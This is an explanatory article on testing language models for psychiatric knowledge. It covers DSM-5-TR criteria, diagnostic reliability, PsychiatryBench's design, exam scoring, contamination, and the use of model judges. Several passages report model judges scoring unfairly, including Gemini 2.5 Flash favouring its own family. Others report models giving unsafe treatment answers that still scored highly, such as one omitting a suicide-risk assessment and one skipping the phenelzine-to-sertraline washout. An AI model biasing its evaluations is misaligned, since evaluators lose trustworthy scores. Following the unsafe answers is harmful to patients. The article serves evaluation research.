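# Testing language models on psychiatric knowledge and clinical reasoning

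## How psychiatrists diagnose, and the kinds of question used to test models

Clinicians, students and patients now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about mental illness. Researchers have been testing the answers since 2023, often with the material psychiatrists train on: multiple-choice exam questions, requests for definitions, and vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). Most of these tests are scored as a percentage. To interpret the score, readers need some idea of what a psychiatric diagnosis is and how often two psychiatrists would give the same one.

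### What goes into a diagnosis

Psychiatry has few diagnostic laboratory tests. Coryell (2026) writes in *Depressive Disorders*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, a reference work for doctors, that no laboratory finding establishes a depressive disorder. Doctors order blood counts and thyroid and vitamin tests to rule out physical illnesses that cause the same symptoms. The diagnosis itself comes from what the patient reports, what the clinician and family observe, and the patient's history. This may change, as the American Psychiatric Association wants the next edition of its diagnostic manual to use biomarkers, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled*. The association published the current edition, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. Many countries instead use the World Health Organization's classification, and tests of models also draw on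 its tenth edition, ICD-10.

A typical DSM-5-TR diagnosis combines a symptom count, a minimum duration, a requirement that the symptoms cause real distress or impairment, and a set of exclusions. Major depressive disorder has all four. According to the criteria reprinted in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), the patient must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and the symptoms must be a change from how the patient functioned before. One of the five has to be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven symptoms on the list are a change in weight or appetite, a change in sleep, visible agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. The symptoms must not be better explained by a drug, a physical illness or another psychiatric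 disorder.

A past manic episode, however long ago, rules out a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. For example, a man of thirty has spent three weeks feeling low almost all day, sleeping badly, exhausted, feeling worthless and unable to concentrate, and he has stopped going to work. His five symptoms, their duration and his obvious impairment point to major depressive disorder. But if four years ago he had ten days of elation and intense energy, hardly slept, talked without pause and put his savings into a hopeless business, the diagnosis is bipolar I disorder, even though his present symptoms are the same. Those ten days were a manic episode, which requires at least a week of elevated, expansive or irritable mood with increased energy or activity, plus at least three of seven further symptoms (four if the mood is only irritable). The treatment changes too, because antidepressants alone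 are not recommended for depressive episodes in bipolar disorder, as Coryell (2023) explains in *Bipolar Disorders*.

If the old episode had been milder, lasting four days and leaving him able to function, it would have been hypomania, and he would have bipolar II disorder. If he had instead been low on most days for two years, with at least two symptoms from a shorter list and no relief lasting more than two months, he would meet the criteria for persistent depressive disorder. A patient can meet the criteria for persistent and major depression at once, as StatPearls' *Persistent Depressive Disorder* (2023) notes, so the correct answer to a case may well include two diagnoses.

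Patients who come in depressed often don't mention a past manic episode unless someone asks, and Coryell adds that relatives are more likely to report it. A good part of the clinician's skill is therefore asking. In a vignette, the writer has already decided whether to include the past episode and, if so, the model only has to notice it.

### How far psychiatrists agree with each other

Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5 in 2013, it ran field trials to test how reliably clinicians could apply the new criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports the results from eleven academic centres. Two randomly assigned clinicians, unaware of any earlier diagnosis, each interviewed the same patient in their usual way and then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria. The two interviews were between four hours and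 two weeks apart (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*).

Simply counting how often the two clinicians agreed would flatter them, since some agreement is luck. The trials therefore used kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At one of the trial sites, in Houston, clinicians diagnosed major depressive disorder in about 36% of patients. Two clinicians making that diagnosis at random at the same rate would agree on 54% of patients (13% both yes and 41% both no). The kappa was 0.25, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of patients. When one clinician diagnosed major depression, the other did so only about half the time. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same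 site, the kappa was 0.69. By the same calculation, the second clinician confirmed a PTSD diagnosis about four times in five.

| Disorder | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at each site | Label in the trial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 | Good |
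| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.27, 0.25, 0.42, 0.13 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.20 (one site) | Questionable |

The labels are open to dispute. In 2012, before the results were out, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter in the American Journal of Psychiatry, objected to the standards that the trials' planners had proposed. It cited a study of children's skin lesions that described its own reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". On that scale, the field trials' kappa of 0.40 for alcohol use disorder, which was labelled "good", would be poor. Results also differed widely between sites, and Regier and colleagues themselves advise caution with the pooled figure for bipolar I disorder.

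Clinicians agreed poorly on depression, even though it is about the most familiar diagnosis in psychiatry. The criteria had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording cannot be the reason. Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to comorbidity, the presence of two or more disorders in one patient. Suppose a patient's symptoms meet the criteria for PTSD, major depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four, while the other decides that PTSD accounts for everything and records only that. They agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. The trials included such patients, along with people whose symptoms were unclear, whereas the field trials for the previous edition had used carefully selected patients and often had two clinicians rate the same videotaped interview.

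Disagreement between clinicians affects how a model's score should be read, but 0.28 is not a ceiling on what a model can score for depression. Some of the disagreement must have arisen because patients told the two interviewers different things. A vignette removes that source, since everyone reads the same words. Someone still has to decide whether overlapping symptoms make one disorder or three, though, and the reference answer (the answer scored as correct) reflects one such decision. When a model loses the mark for giving an extra diagnosis in a case with a lot of comorbidity, it may have made a mistake, or it may have divided the symptoms as some clinicians would.

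### Recall and clinical reasoning

A recall task is a question that a model can answer from memorised facts, such as what "thought withdrawal" means (the belief that an outside force is removing one's thoughts) or which class a drug belongs to. A clinical reasoning task requires the model to apply knowledge to a particular patient, for example by diagnosing the man above or planning his treatment. The distinction matters because a model could have memorised all of DSM-5-TR and still misapply it.

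A question's format does not reliably show whether it tests reasoning or recall, and the same vignette can test reasoning in one model and recall in another. Teaching cases are meant to illustrate a disorder, so they tend to include the typical signs and leave out distracting details. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of mania can match "hardly slept, talked without pause, spent his savings" to the right label without checking how long the symptoms lasted or whether anything rules the diagnosis out. If the case itself was in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may only be recalling the answer.

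Exam questions that ask for a fact can also require reasoning. One type of multiple-choice question describes a patient with certain abnormal movements and a family history of psychiatric illness, and asks where the gene responsible is located. The model has to work out the disease before it can use what it has learned about the gene's location. Extended matching items (EMIs), in which several short cases share one list of possible answers, are even harder to classify as tests of knowledge or reasoning. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) lists them under foundational knowledge in one passage and describes them in another as a test of "deeper clinical reasoning". Both descriptions seem fair, because choosing from 8 to 15 similar disorders requires finer distinctions than choosing from four, but the model can still rely on the answer being on the list.

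Researchers have also tested models on material other than exams and teaching cases. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies from well-ranked journals, published between 2023 and October 2025. Six used medical examinations, ten used vignettes, thirteen used records or other data from real patients, six used personal writing such as diaries and messages, and six used social media posts. Only thirteen checked a model against clinicians' assessments on real patient data. Other tests cover the step before diagnosis, in which the clinician assesses the patient's mental state. Vignettes usually leave this step out, because the writer has already turned the patient's own words into terms such as "pressured speech" or "low mood". *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological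 assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians. The models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 features of the patient's mental state.

### PsychiatryBench

PsychiatryBench has eleven task types and covers more of these kinds of question than most tests do. Fouda and colleagues released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. They drew its content from thirteen textbooks, casebooks and exam-preparation books, including *DSM-5 Clinical Cases*, *100 Cases in Psychiatry* and Stahl's casebooks on psychiatric drugs. Licensed psychiatrists chose the passages, and the team turned them into questions with reference answers and threw out items that were ambiguous, repetitive or too easy. The team also removed the explanations that the books print beside multiple-choice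 answers.

| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Competence it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 467 | Name the likely disorder in a vignette, or the set of disorders that could explain it | Diagnostic reasoning |
| Classification | 418 | Assign a case its broad category and its specific disorder or disorders, from fixed lists | Diagnostic reasoning |
| Treatment | 258 | Choose drugs, psychotherapy or hospital admission for a patient | Treatment decision-making |
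| Treatment follow-up | 27 | Adjust treatment after reports of new symptoms, side effects or test results | Treatment decision-making |
| Management plan | 337 | Write a full care plan, including risk assessment and follow-up | Management planning |
| Clinical approach | 56 | Explain what to ask, examine and rule out first | Clinical approach |
| Sequential question answering | 32 | Answer a series of linked questions about one case | Sequential reasoning |
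| Mental QA | 326 | Define terms and explain concepts | Foundational knowledge |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,353 | Pick one of four or five options | Foundational knowledge |
| Extended matching items | 277 sets, and 1,037 single questions made from such sets | Match each short case to an option on a shared list | Foundational knowledge |
| Exams | 600 | Sit a simulated paper, half multiple-choice and half extended matching | None assigned; described as recall and decision-making |

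The published total of 5,188 items includes the extended matching material twice, once as whole sets and once as separated questions. Without the separated questions there are 4,151 items, of which 2,230, a little over half, are in exam formats.

The tasks at the other end follow a patient or a line of reasoning through several steps. Treatment follow-up has 27 items, only six of which go on to a second round of follow-up. With only 27 items, changing one answer's score from zero to full marks moves the task's average by 3.7 points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the multiple-choice questions. Small differences between models on treatment follow-up therefore mean very little. The diagnosis task is also effectively smaller than its 467 items, because they draw on 295 distinct patient histories. A model that misreads one history may lose marks on several items.

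Unlike the other questions, the clinical approach questions were based on books that supplied cases without questions, so Fouda and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write them. People then checked each question for clinical relevance. The benchmark also evaluates Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is hard to say whether writing the questions gave the model an advantage, but anyone building a similar test would do better not to evaluate the model that writes the questions.

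*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers adult outpatient psychiatry, including older patients. It leaves out psychotherapy and counselling, and has little on emergencies such as imminent suicide risk, delirium or mania that requires admission. Some cases involve physical illnesses that mimic psychiatric ones, but the benchmark doesn't cover these systematically, so it hardly tests whether a model checks for thyroid disease before diagnosing depression. Child psychiatry is officially out of scope, but the preprint uses a ten-year-old boy with autism to illustrate the sequential task.

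Fouda and colleagues concede that teaching cases are cleaner than the incomplete, shifting stories real patients tell, and that scores may therefore overstate how reliable a model would be in ordinary practice. The books are also American and European, and the reference answers follow their conventions. A patient who describes distress mainly through bodily complaints, or whose family explains an illness in religious terms, may be routine for a psychiatrist in Cairo or Lagos but rare in these books.

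## Testing recall with exam questions and definitions

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest items to score in a benchmark like PsychiatryBench. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's letter matches the answer key. But testers must first make small decisions about the questions, the prompt and how to read the model's answers, and some of these can change the score by more than the gap between two leading models.

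### Setting up the test

Most researchers take their questions from exam-preparation books. Hanss (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, used 150 questions from a practice test for the American psychiatry board exam. Neubauer, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models ChatGPT and Gemini*, chose 150 from a study guide for child and adolescent psychiatry, drawing on every chapter. They left out questions on American law, health care and drug approvals, and on concepts that clinicians in their German setting seldom use. These exclusions are reasonable, but the scores can no longer be compared with those of American candidates who sit the full exam. Using a complete exam avoids this problem. *Assessing the Performance of Chatbots on the Taiwan Psychiatry Licensing Examination* describes a test on all 100 questions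 of Taiwan's 2024 exam, including 12 on forensic psychiatry and ethics.

Any large bank is likely to contain some bad questions. Neubauer and colleagues found an error in their study guide. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran 28 model set-ups on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions. They flagged 108 questions that might depend on a picture the models never received. A clinician should read every question that all the models get wrong, because the answer key may be wrong.

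Testers should remove a book's printed explanations, as Fouda and colleagues did, because one leftover sentence can reveal the answer. Freyer and colleagues also stored the answer key separately from the questions and checked the text sent to the models for leaked solutions.

Hanss used a plain prompt that told the model to answer from the best available scientific evidence, because an ordinary user would not write an elaborate one. Fouda and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the one that scored highest, so their scores are closer to a best case. Their multiple-choice prompt also contradicts itself by requesting "only one answer" and then adding that "Multiple answers could be provided", although any answer with more than one letter scores zero. A model could easily lose marks this way. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a study of four 2025 models on the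 Japanese medical licensing exam, lists selecting extra options among the main errors.

Many prompts also forbid explanations. This stops a model in ordinary mode from working through the question in its response, while a model in thinking mode can still reason before it answers. On PsychiatryBench's multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.0% in ordinary mode and 89.2% in thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same in both modes, at 79.5% and 79.4%. Papers should therefore report the mode as well as the model's name with each score.

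Finally, a program has to find the letter in the model's reply. Fouda and colleagues report that reasoning models often gave it within a long justification, and they wrote separate extraction rules for different models' styles. Such rules can extract the wrong letter. For example, a program that looks for the first standalone capital letter will read "A careful reading favours C" as A. Freyer and colleagues instead told the models to return a single labelled field containing one letter. If the reply was unreadable, they sent the same question again, up to ten more times, and stopped at the first readable answer, whether it was right or wrong. They counted anything still unreadable as an error. This rule is worth copying because retrying wrong answers too would inflate the score.

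### Shuffling the options and repeating the question

Language models can favour an option because of its place in the list. For example, a model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and picks A for the rest will score 82 if A is right for 12 of the other 30, but 72 if A is right for only 2. Shuffling the options before each attempt evens out the effect of position.

Neubauer and colleagues asked every question ten times and shuffled the five options each time. Hanss reports no shuffling, and Freyer and colleagues kept the original order. Shuffling guards against bias toward certain answer positions, but Neubauer and colleagues don't break their results down by position, so their study doesn't show how large the bias is. A tester could measure it by asking each question five times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and comparing accuracy by position. Options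 such as "all of the above" or "both A and C" would need to be rewritten or removed first.

In March 2025, ChatGPT 4o averaged 78.9% on the child psychiatry questions, o1-mini 76.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 76.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 68.3%. The models got most questions right on all ten attempts, but on 12 questions the four models together averaged less than 10% correct. They often repeated the same wrong answer even though the order of the options changed, so the cause must be something in the content. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that the underlying literature is sometimes inconsistent. The hard questions included several on drug treatment, where research in children is limited and mixed.

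Hanss also asked each question ten times, but used only the first attempt to measure accuracy. GPT-3.5 got 58.0% right, GPT-4 84.0% and GPT-4o 87.3%. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by five questions, which could easily be chance. To measure consistency, Hanss worked out how often the model chose each of the five options for a given question and took the variance of those proportions. Ten identical answers give 0.2, the maximum. A split of eight to two gives 0.12, and an even spread over the options gives 0. GPT-4 averaged 0.194 on the questions it got right and 0.120 on those it got wrong.

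Going by Hanss's percentages, GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on about 119 of the 150 questions, and it was right on about 113 of those, or 95%. On the other 31 or so, where its answers varied, it was right about 40% of the time. Neither GPT-4's nor GPT-4o's confidence ratings were related to accuracy. GPT-4o rated its chances of being right above 70 out of 100 on every question, including those it then got wrong.

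From the second attempt on, however, the prompt listed the model's previous answers. Hanss did this to bring out inconsistency in few attempts, but the list may lead a model to repeat its earlier answers or to try something else. The 95% is therefore specific to that procedure and might not hold for ten fresh conversations. Even in fresh conversations, a model can be consistently wrong. GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer ten times on about six questions.

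Asking each of 150 questions ten times reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but the sample is still 150 questions. A score of 84% therefore has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

### What models have scored

Early results in psychiatry were modest. *AI in Psychiatric Education and Training From 2016 to 2024* (Weightman, Chur-Hansen and Clark, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) tested three models on three psychiatry exams in Mandarin. GPT-4 scored between 60% and 69%, Google's Bard between 36% and 42%, and Meta's Llama-2 between 24% and 34%.

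PsychiatryBench covers fifteen models released between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025:

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 74.2 (Qwen 3 32B) | 89.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode) |
| Exams | 65.3 (Qwen 3 32B) | 80.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| EMIs, whole sets | 72.2 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 89.1 (GPT-5, thinking mode) |
| Definitions | 79.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking mode) | 92.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode) |

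GPT-5 scored 79.8% on the exams, which mix multiple-choice questions with EMIs, and 87.1% and 89.1% on the separate tasks for those two formats. The format can't explain the lower exam score, so the exam questions are probably harder.

Asking for definitions tests recall without offering answer choices. The model has to explain a term such as "bizarre delusions" in its own words, and another language model, called a model judge, rates the answer from 0 to 100. A score of 92.5 is therefore an average rating, not the percentage of definitions that were correct. Qwen 3 32B came last on both multiple-choice questions and exams but third on definitions, with 90.6. It may recall terms better than other facts, or its writing style may lead the judge to give it higher ratings.

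In *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatry Training*, Çelik, Özer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 psychiatry questions in October 2025. Several of these models also appear in PsychiatryBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.8% and GPT-5 92.6%, while Grok-3 came last with 84.2%. The study compares questions in the style of the American and Turkish medical exams, but only 25 are official questions, all from American samples. The team wrote 25 more to resemble the Turkish exam and another 50 of its own.

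The study's statistical tests are less reliable than its counts. Each model answered the same 100 questions in five sessions, and Çelik and colleagues treated the resulting 4,500 answers as independent observations, which overstates the evidence. Some of the published test results also don't match the published counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 470 of 500 answers right and Grok-3 got 421, which gives a chi-square of about 25, but the paper reports 11.25. The study does support the finding that the best models of late 2025 got more than nine in ten of these questions right, but it can't rank them because the top three are less than two questions apart.

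Scores are slightly lower on a much larger set of 8,849 psychiatric questions, which Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) drew from six public collections for *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*. GPT-5 scored 89.5% and GPT-4o 84.0%. To keep only the difficult questions, Lin and colleagues narrowed the set to 1,737 that fewer than nine of thirteen models had answered correctly. Senior medical students scored 30.85% on these, and the best of the small models that Lin and colleagues trained scored 32.35%. Some of these questions are no doubt hard, but selecting questions that models miss also selects those with a wrong or disputed answer key, so a low score on such a set is difficult to interpret.

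For models in use in late 2026, the nearest evidence comes from general medicine. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues measured MedQA scores between 78.3% and 96.9% for fifteen configurations of ordinary language models. Psychiatry scores have probably risen too, but an exam does little to distinguish models when several of them score above 90%.

A model's psychiatry score means little without the name of the test, because the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 87.3% on Hanss's questions, 84.0% on Lin's and 78.9% on Neubauer's. Çelik and colleagues report that it scored 72.7% on the Chinese counsellor exam used in *Evaluation of large language models on mental health*.

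### Extended matching items

Scoring is less obvious when several cases share one list of options. Suppose an EMI set has five short cases and a list of ten disorders with psychotic symptoms. In one case, a 21-year-old student has heard voices, spoken incoherently and neglected himself for three months. The correct answer is schizophreniform disorder, because schizophrenia requires at least six months of illness. The model chooses schizophrenia but gets the other four cases right. Under Fouda and colleagues' rule, the set scores 0.8, while an all-or-nothing rule would give 0. If the model names two disorders for one case, that case scores zero even when one of them is correct.

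The benchmark's EMI score is the average over all sets, so a case in a short set counts for more than a case in a long one. If a second set has two cases and the model gets one right, the two sets average 0.65, although the model has solved five of the seven cases, or 0.71. Either figure is defensible, but a report should specify which it uses.

Fouda and colleagues also tested whether the format changes the result. They took 144 sets, containing 514 cases by their count, and compared five models' answers when each case was presented within its set and when it was presented alone with the same list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right both times or wrong both times on 95.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 on 78.3%.

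A model that is usually right will agree with itself fairly often by chance, so kappa is useful here too. Calculated from the published counts, kappa is 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 got 74 cases right only when they were presented singly and 24 right only when they were presented in a set. Its accuracy was 84% on single cases and 73% in sets. Fouda and colleagues suggest that the cases in a set interfere with one another. The model may also have lost track of which answer belonged to which case.

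The DeepSeek-R1 figures need checking, however. The model's reported average is 72.0% on these 144 sets and 85.8% on all 277, which would require an average slightly above 100% on the remaining 133. The counts for individual models also add up to 452, 516 or 529 cases, not 514. Fouda and colleagues did not report running each format twice. Some answers would have changed between two identical runs, so the format can't explain all of the 21.7% that changed. Repeating the comparison with every case asked at least twice in each format would show whether answers change more between formats than within them.

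### Contamination

A textbook question is a poor test of a model that has already seen the answer. Published books print questions and answers together, and their text may end up in training data, directly or through copies online. Hanss's source went online in March 2020, before OpenAI trained any of the three models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the source was included. Hanss notes that larger models can memorise more, which may explain part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But Hanss also notes that models are more likely to memorise passages that recur often in their training data, and specialist exam questions may not.

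A recall test is less informative if the model saw the questions during training, because it may have memorised the answers. A model that has memorised that the answer to question 43 is C gets the same mark as one that learned from a textbook that lithium can damage the kidneys, but only the second is likely to answer a reworded question correctly.

One way to check whether a model is relying on memorised questions is to write new ones and keep them unpublished until the test is over. A model that relies on memorisation should do worse on the new questions. But the nine models tested by Çelik and colleagues averaged 92.1% on the team's own unpublished questions and 83.8% on the public American ones. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the new questions may have been easier. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test based on Australian mental health ethics, raises the same possibility, since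 models did worse on real exam questions than on questions that other models had written.

Giving both sets to people as well would help show whether the new questions are harder. If psychiatry trainees score 75% on the old questions and 70% on the new, while a model falls from 90% to 75%, then five of the model's fifteen lost points reflect harder questions and ten need another explanation. Publishing new questions can also make them less useful for later tests, because developers may collect them for training. Çelik and colleagues have since published theirs in a supplement. Hanss ran the models under a university licence that prevents OpenAI from storing the questions or training on them, a sensible precaution for anyone with unpublished questions.

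Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it allows two checks. A tester can change details that should make no difference, such as the patient's name or job or the order of the options, and see whether the model's answer stays the same. The tester can also change a detail that matters. If the student in the EMI example has been ill for eight months instead of three, the answer becomes schizophrenia. A model that still answers schizophreniform disorder may have memorised the original question, or it may have overlooked the duration. Comparing its errors on altered textbook questions with its errors on altered new questions would help to distinguish these explanations. A psychiatrist should confirm the new answer each time, because a small edit can leave a case with two defensible diagnoses.

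Fouda and colleagues accept that their textbooks are probably in the training data of many of the models they tested, but argue that PsychiatryBench is still valuable because it mainly uses new task formats that test whether models can apply knowledge rather than recall it by rote. This argument is unconvincing for the exam material, which makes up more than half of the benchmark. The team relabelled the options and removed the explanations, but the questions and answers still come from the books.

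The reply is stronger for the written cases, where memorising an answer letter doesn't help. But the casebooks discuss their cases at length, and PsychiatryBench uses those discussions as its reference answers. A model that has memorised a discussion could reproduce its main points without working through the case. Fouda and colleagues propose using newly written cases in future work. Until someone tests models on such cases, their claim that the benchmark measures application remains a plausible assumption.

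## Scoring free-text answers

Clinicians or a model judge can score a free-text answer such as a treatment plan, which has no answer letter for a program to check. The model judge can compare the answer with a reference answer or check it against a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. PsychiatryBench compares answers with a reference for seven of its eleven tasks, so the accuracy of its results on diagnosis, treatment and management depends on the accuracy of that comparison.

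### What each method costs and where it errs

Clinicians take a long time to rate answers. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three people with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 mental health conversations. Each set of ten took 5 to 10 minutes, so all 1,000 sets took roughly 80 to 170 hours. At that pace, one clinician would need about 190 to 380 hours to rate the 22,500 or so answers that fifteen models gave to PsychiatryBench's open questions, and a treatment plan probably takes longer to read than a chat reply.

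Clinicians also disagree about what a good answer is, much as they disagreed about diagnoses in the DSM-5 field trials. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of training and had them rate 360 answers from four models on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

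Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the model's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement, but asking two yes-or-no questions would probably resolve most of it. The psychiatrists may have disagreed less than some of the other low figures suggest. On the two scales for potential harm, one psychiatrist's average ratings were above 4.7 out of 5, and when nearly every answer gets the same rating, the ICC can be low even if raters differ little.

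Comparing answers with a reference is much cheaper than paying clinicians to grade them, because a textbook can supply the reference and a language model can make the comparison. But the model may mark down a good answer that differs from the reference, or accept a dangerous one that resembles it.

Weighted criteria take more work at the start because clinicians have to list, for each question, what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid, and decide how many points each item is worth. The judge then decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. Clinicians therefore control what counts as serious, but the list can't catch an error that nobody foresaw. Writing criteria for each question seems worth the effort, since *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which question-specific criteria worked better than general ones.

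### How PsychiatryBench chose its judge

Fouda and colleagues began with two candidate prompts for the judge. GPT-4.5 wrote one, which gave 40 points for the main diagnosis and 30 each for the differential diagnosis and the reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote the other, which described what an answer must contain to earn 0, 50, 75, 90 or 100 and included two worked examples.

The team chose Gemini's prompt, mainly because models agreed more often when using it. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and LearnLM (a Google model for education) matched one another's output on 57 to 62 of 66 samples, compared with 12 to 41 under GPT-4.5's prompt. The comparison also included a GPT model, which never matched any of the other three under Gemini's prompt. Agreement between models is weak evidence that the scores are right, since judges that gave every answer 75 would agree perfectly, however good or bad the answers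 were.

One of the worked examples in Gemini's prompt is clearly wrong. The reference answer lists delirium, substance intoxication, withdrawal delirium and intellectual disability, while the model's answer lists Alzheimer's disease and three other dementias. The lists have no diagnosis in common, yet the example awards 75, which the prompt reserves for answers with the correct main diagnosis. The team's printed task templates include the diagnosis prompt without the worked examples, so it is unclear whether this one affected the published scores.

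The team then had three candidate judges score five models' answers to diagnostic questions:

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek Chat | Gemini 2 Pro | Gemini 2 Thinking | QWQ 32 | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM | 61.0 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.8 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 8.6 |

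Fouda and colleagues wanted a judge that ranked models consistently and could tell good answers from bad. They chose Llama 3.3 70B, describing its scores as "higher and more discriminating". Llama's scores were higher, but they separated the five models least. The top-ranked model also varied by judge. It was QWQ 32 with LearnLM, Gemini 2 Pro with Llama and DeepSeek Chat with GPT-4o mini. Fouda and colleagues also say that Llama's scores matched expert review, but they give no figures.

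In the final set-up, Llama grades each answer from 0 to 100 without giving an explanation, and the task's score is the mean of those grades. On the clinical approach task, ten of the fifteen models averaged between 89.2 and 90.2. Llama probably gave most of their answers a 90, in which case the task can't show which of those models is better.

Under the prompt for the sequential task, the judge also has to average its six scores. In a published sample case, it gave five scores of 90 and one of 100, then reported an overall score of 90, although the mean is 91.7. Testers should calculate the average with a program instead.

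### Testing the defence of the judge

Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no panel of psychiatrists to validate the scores, and that Llama was both the judge and one of the fifteen models tested. They argue that the judge only compares answers with an expert's, so it doesn't have to make clinical judgments.

An expert reference answer still leaves a lot to the judge. In the paper's own comparison, all three judges were meant to score against the same kind of reference, yet their average scores ranged from 58 to 77. The prompts also require clinical judgment, because they tell the judge not to penalise extra information if it is medically accurate. The judge can't use the reference answer to check information it doesn't mention.

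The reference can also be a poor answer to the question. In one published case, a 12-year-old boy developed compulsions and a facial tic after a streptococcal throat infection, and the task is to give the differential diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first listed PANDAS, a proposed childhood disorder in which such an infection triggers obsessive-compulsive symptoms, followed by Sydenham chorea, obsessive-compulsive disorder and Tourette's. The reference is a textbook passage that surveys illnesses that cause anxiety, from thyroid disease to Parkinson's, and mentions PANDAS only in passing. The judge gave the model a score of 30, although its list fits the boy better than the passage does.

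Llama judging its own answers seems a less serious problem. If it had strongly favoured them, it should have ranked much higher on the tasks it judged than on those scored by matching letters. Among the fifteen models, Llama ranked 11th on multiple-choice questions, 14th on exams and last on EMIs. On the seven tasks it judged, it ranked 10th on average, and last on the sequential task. The small difference could come from favouritism or real strengths.

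Other judges have shown clearer favouritism. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models judged 3,000 messages written by models from the same three companies in mental health, companionship and coaching conversations. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored messages from its own family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Going by the published averages, it also scored the other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher, so only around 0.4 points look like favouritism. The GPT and Claude judges each scored messages from their own family slightly lower than the other judges did.

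### A dangerous answer with a high score

A treatment plan can match most of the points in a reference answer, and so get a high similarity score, but still be unsafe. One of PsychiatryBench's sample cases is a man who is low in mood and convinced that his neighbours are persecuting him. The reference answer on treatment begins with his risk of harming himself or others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer scored 90, although it doesn't propose assessing that risk and mentions it only as a possible reason for later compulsory treatment.

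An invented case shows how much scores can differ between methods. A man with severe depression stopped taking phenelzine, an older antidepressant, three days ago because it hadn't helped. The reference answer recommends sertraline at 50 mg a day, cognitive behavioural therapy, a discussion of suicidal thoughts with a safety plan, and a review within two weeks of starting the drug. It also warns that he must wait two weeks after his last dose of phenelzine before taking sertraline, because the combination can cause serotonin syndrome, which can be fatal. A model's answer gives the same plan but has him start sertraline today.

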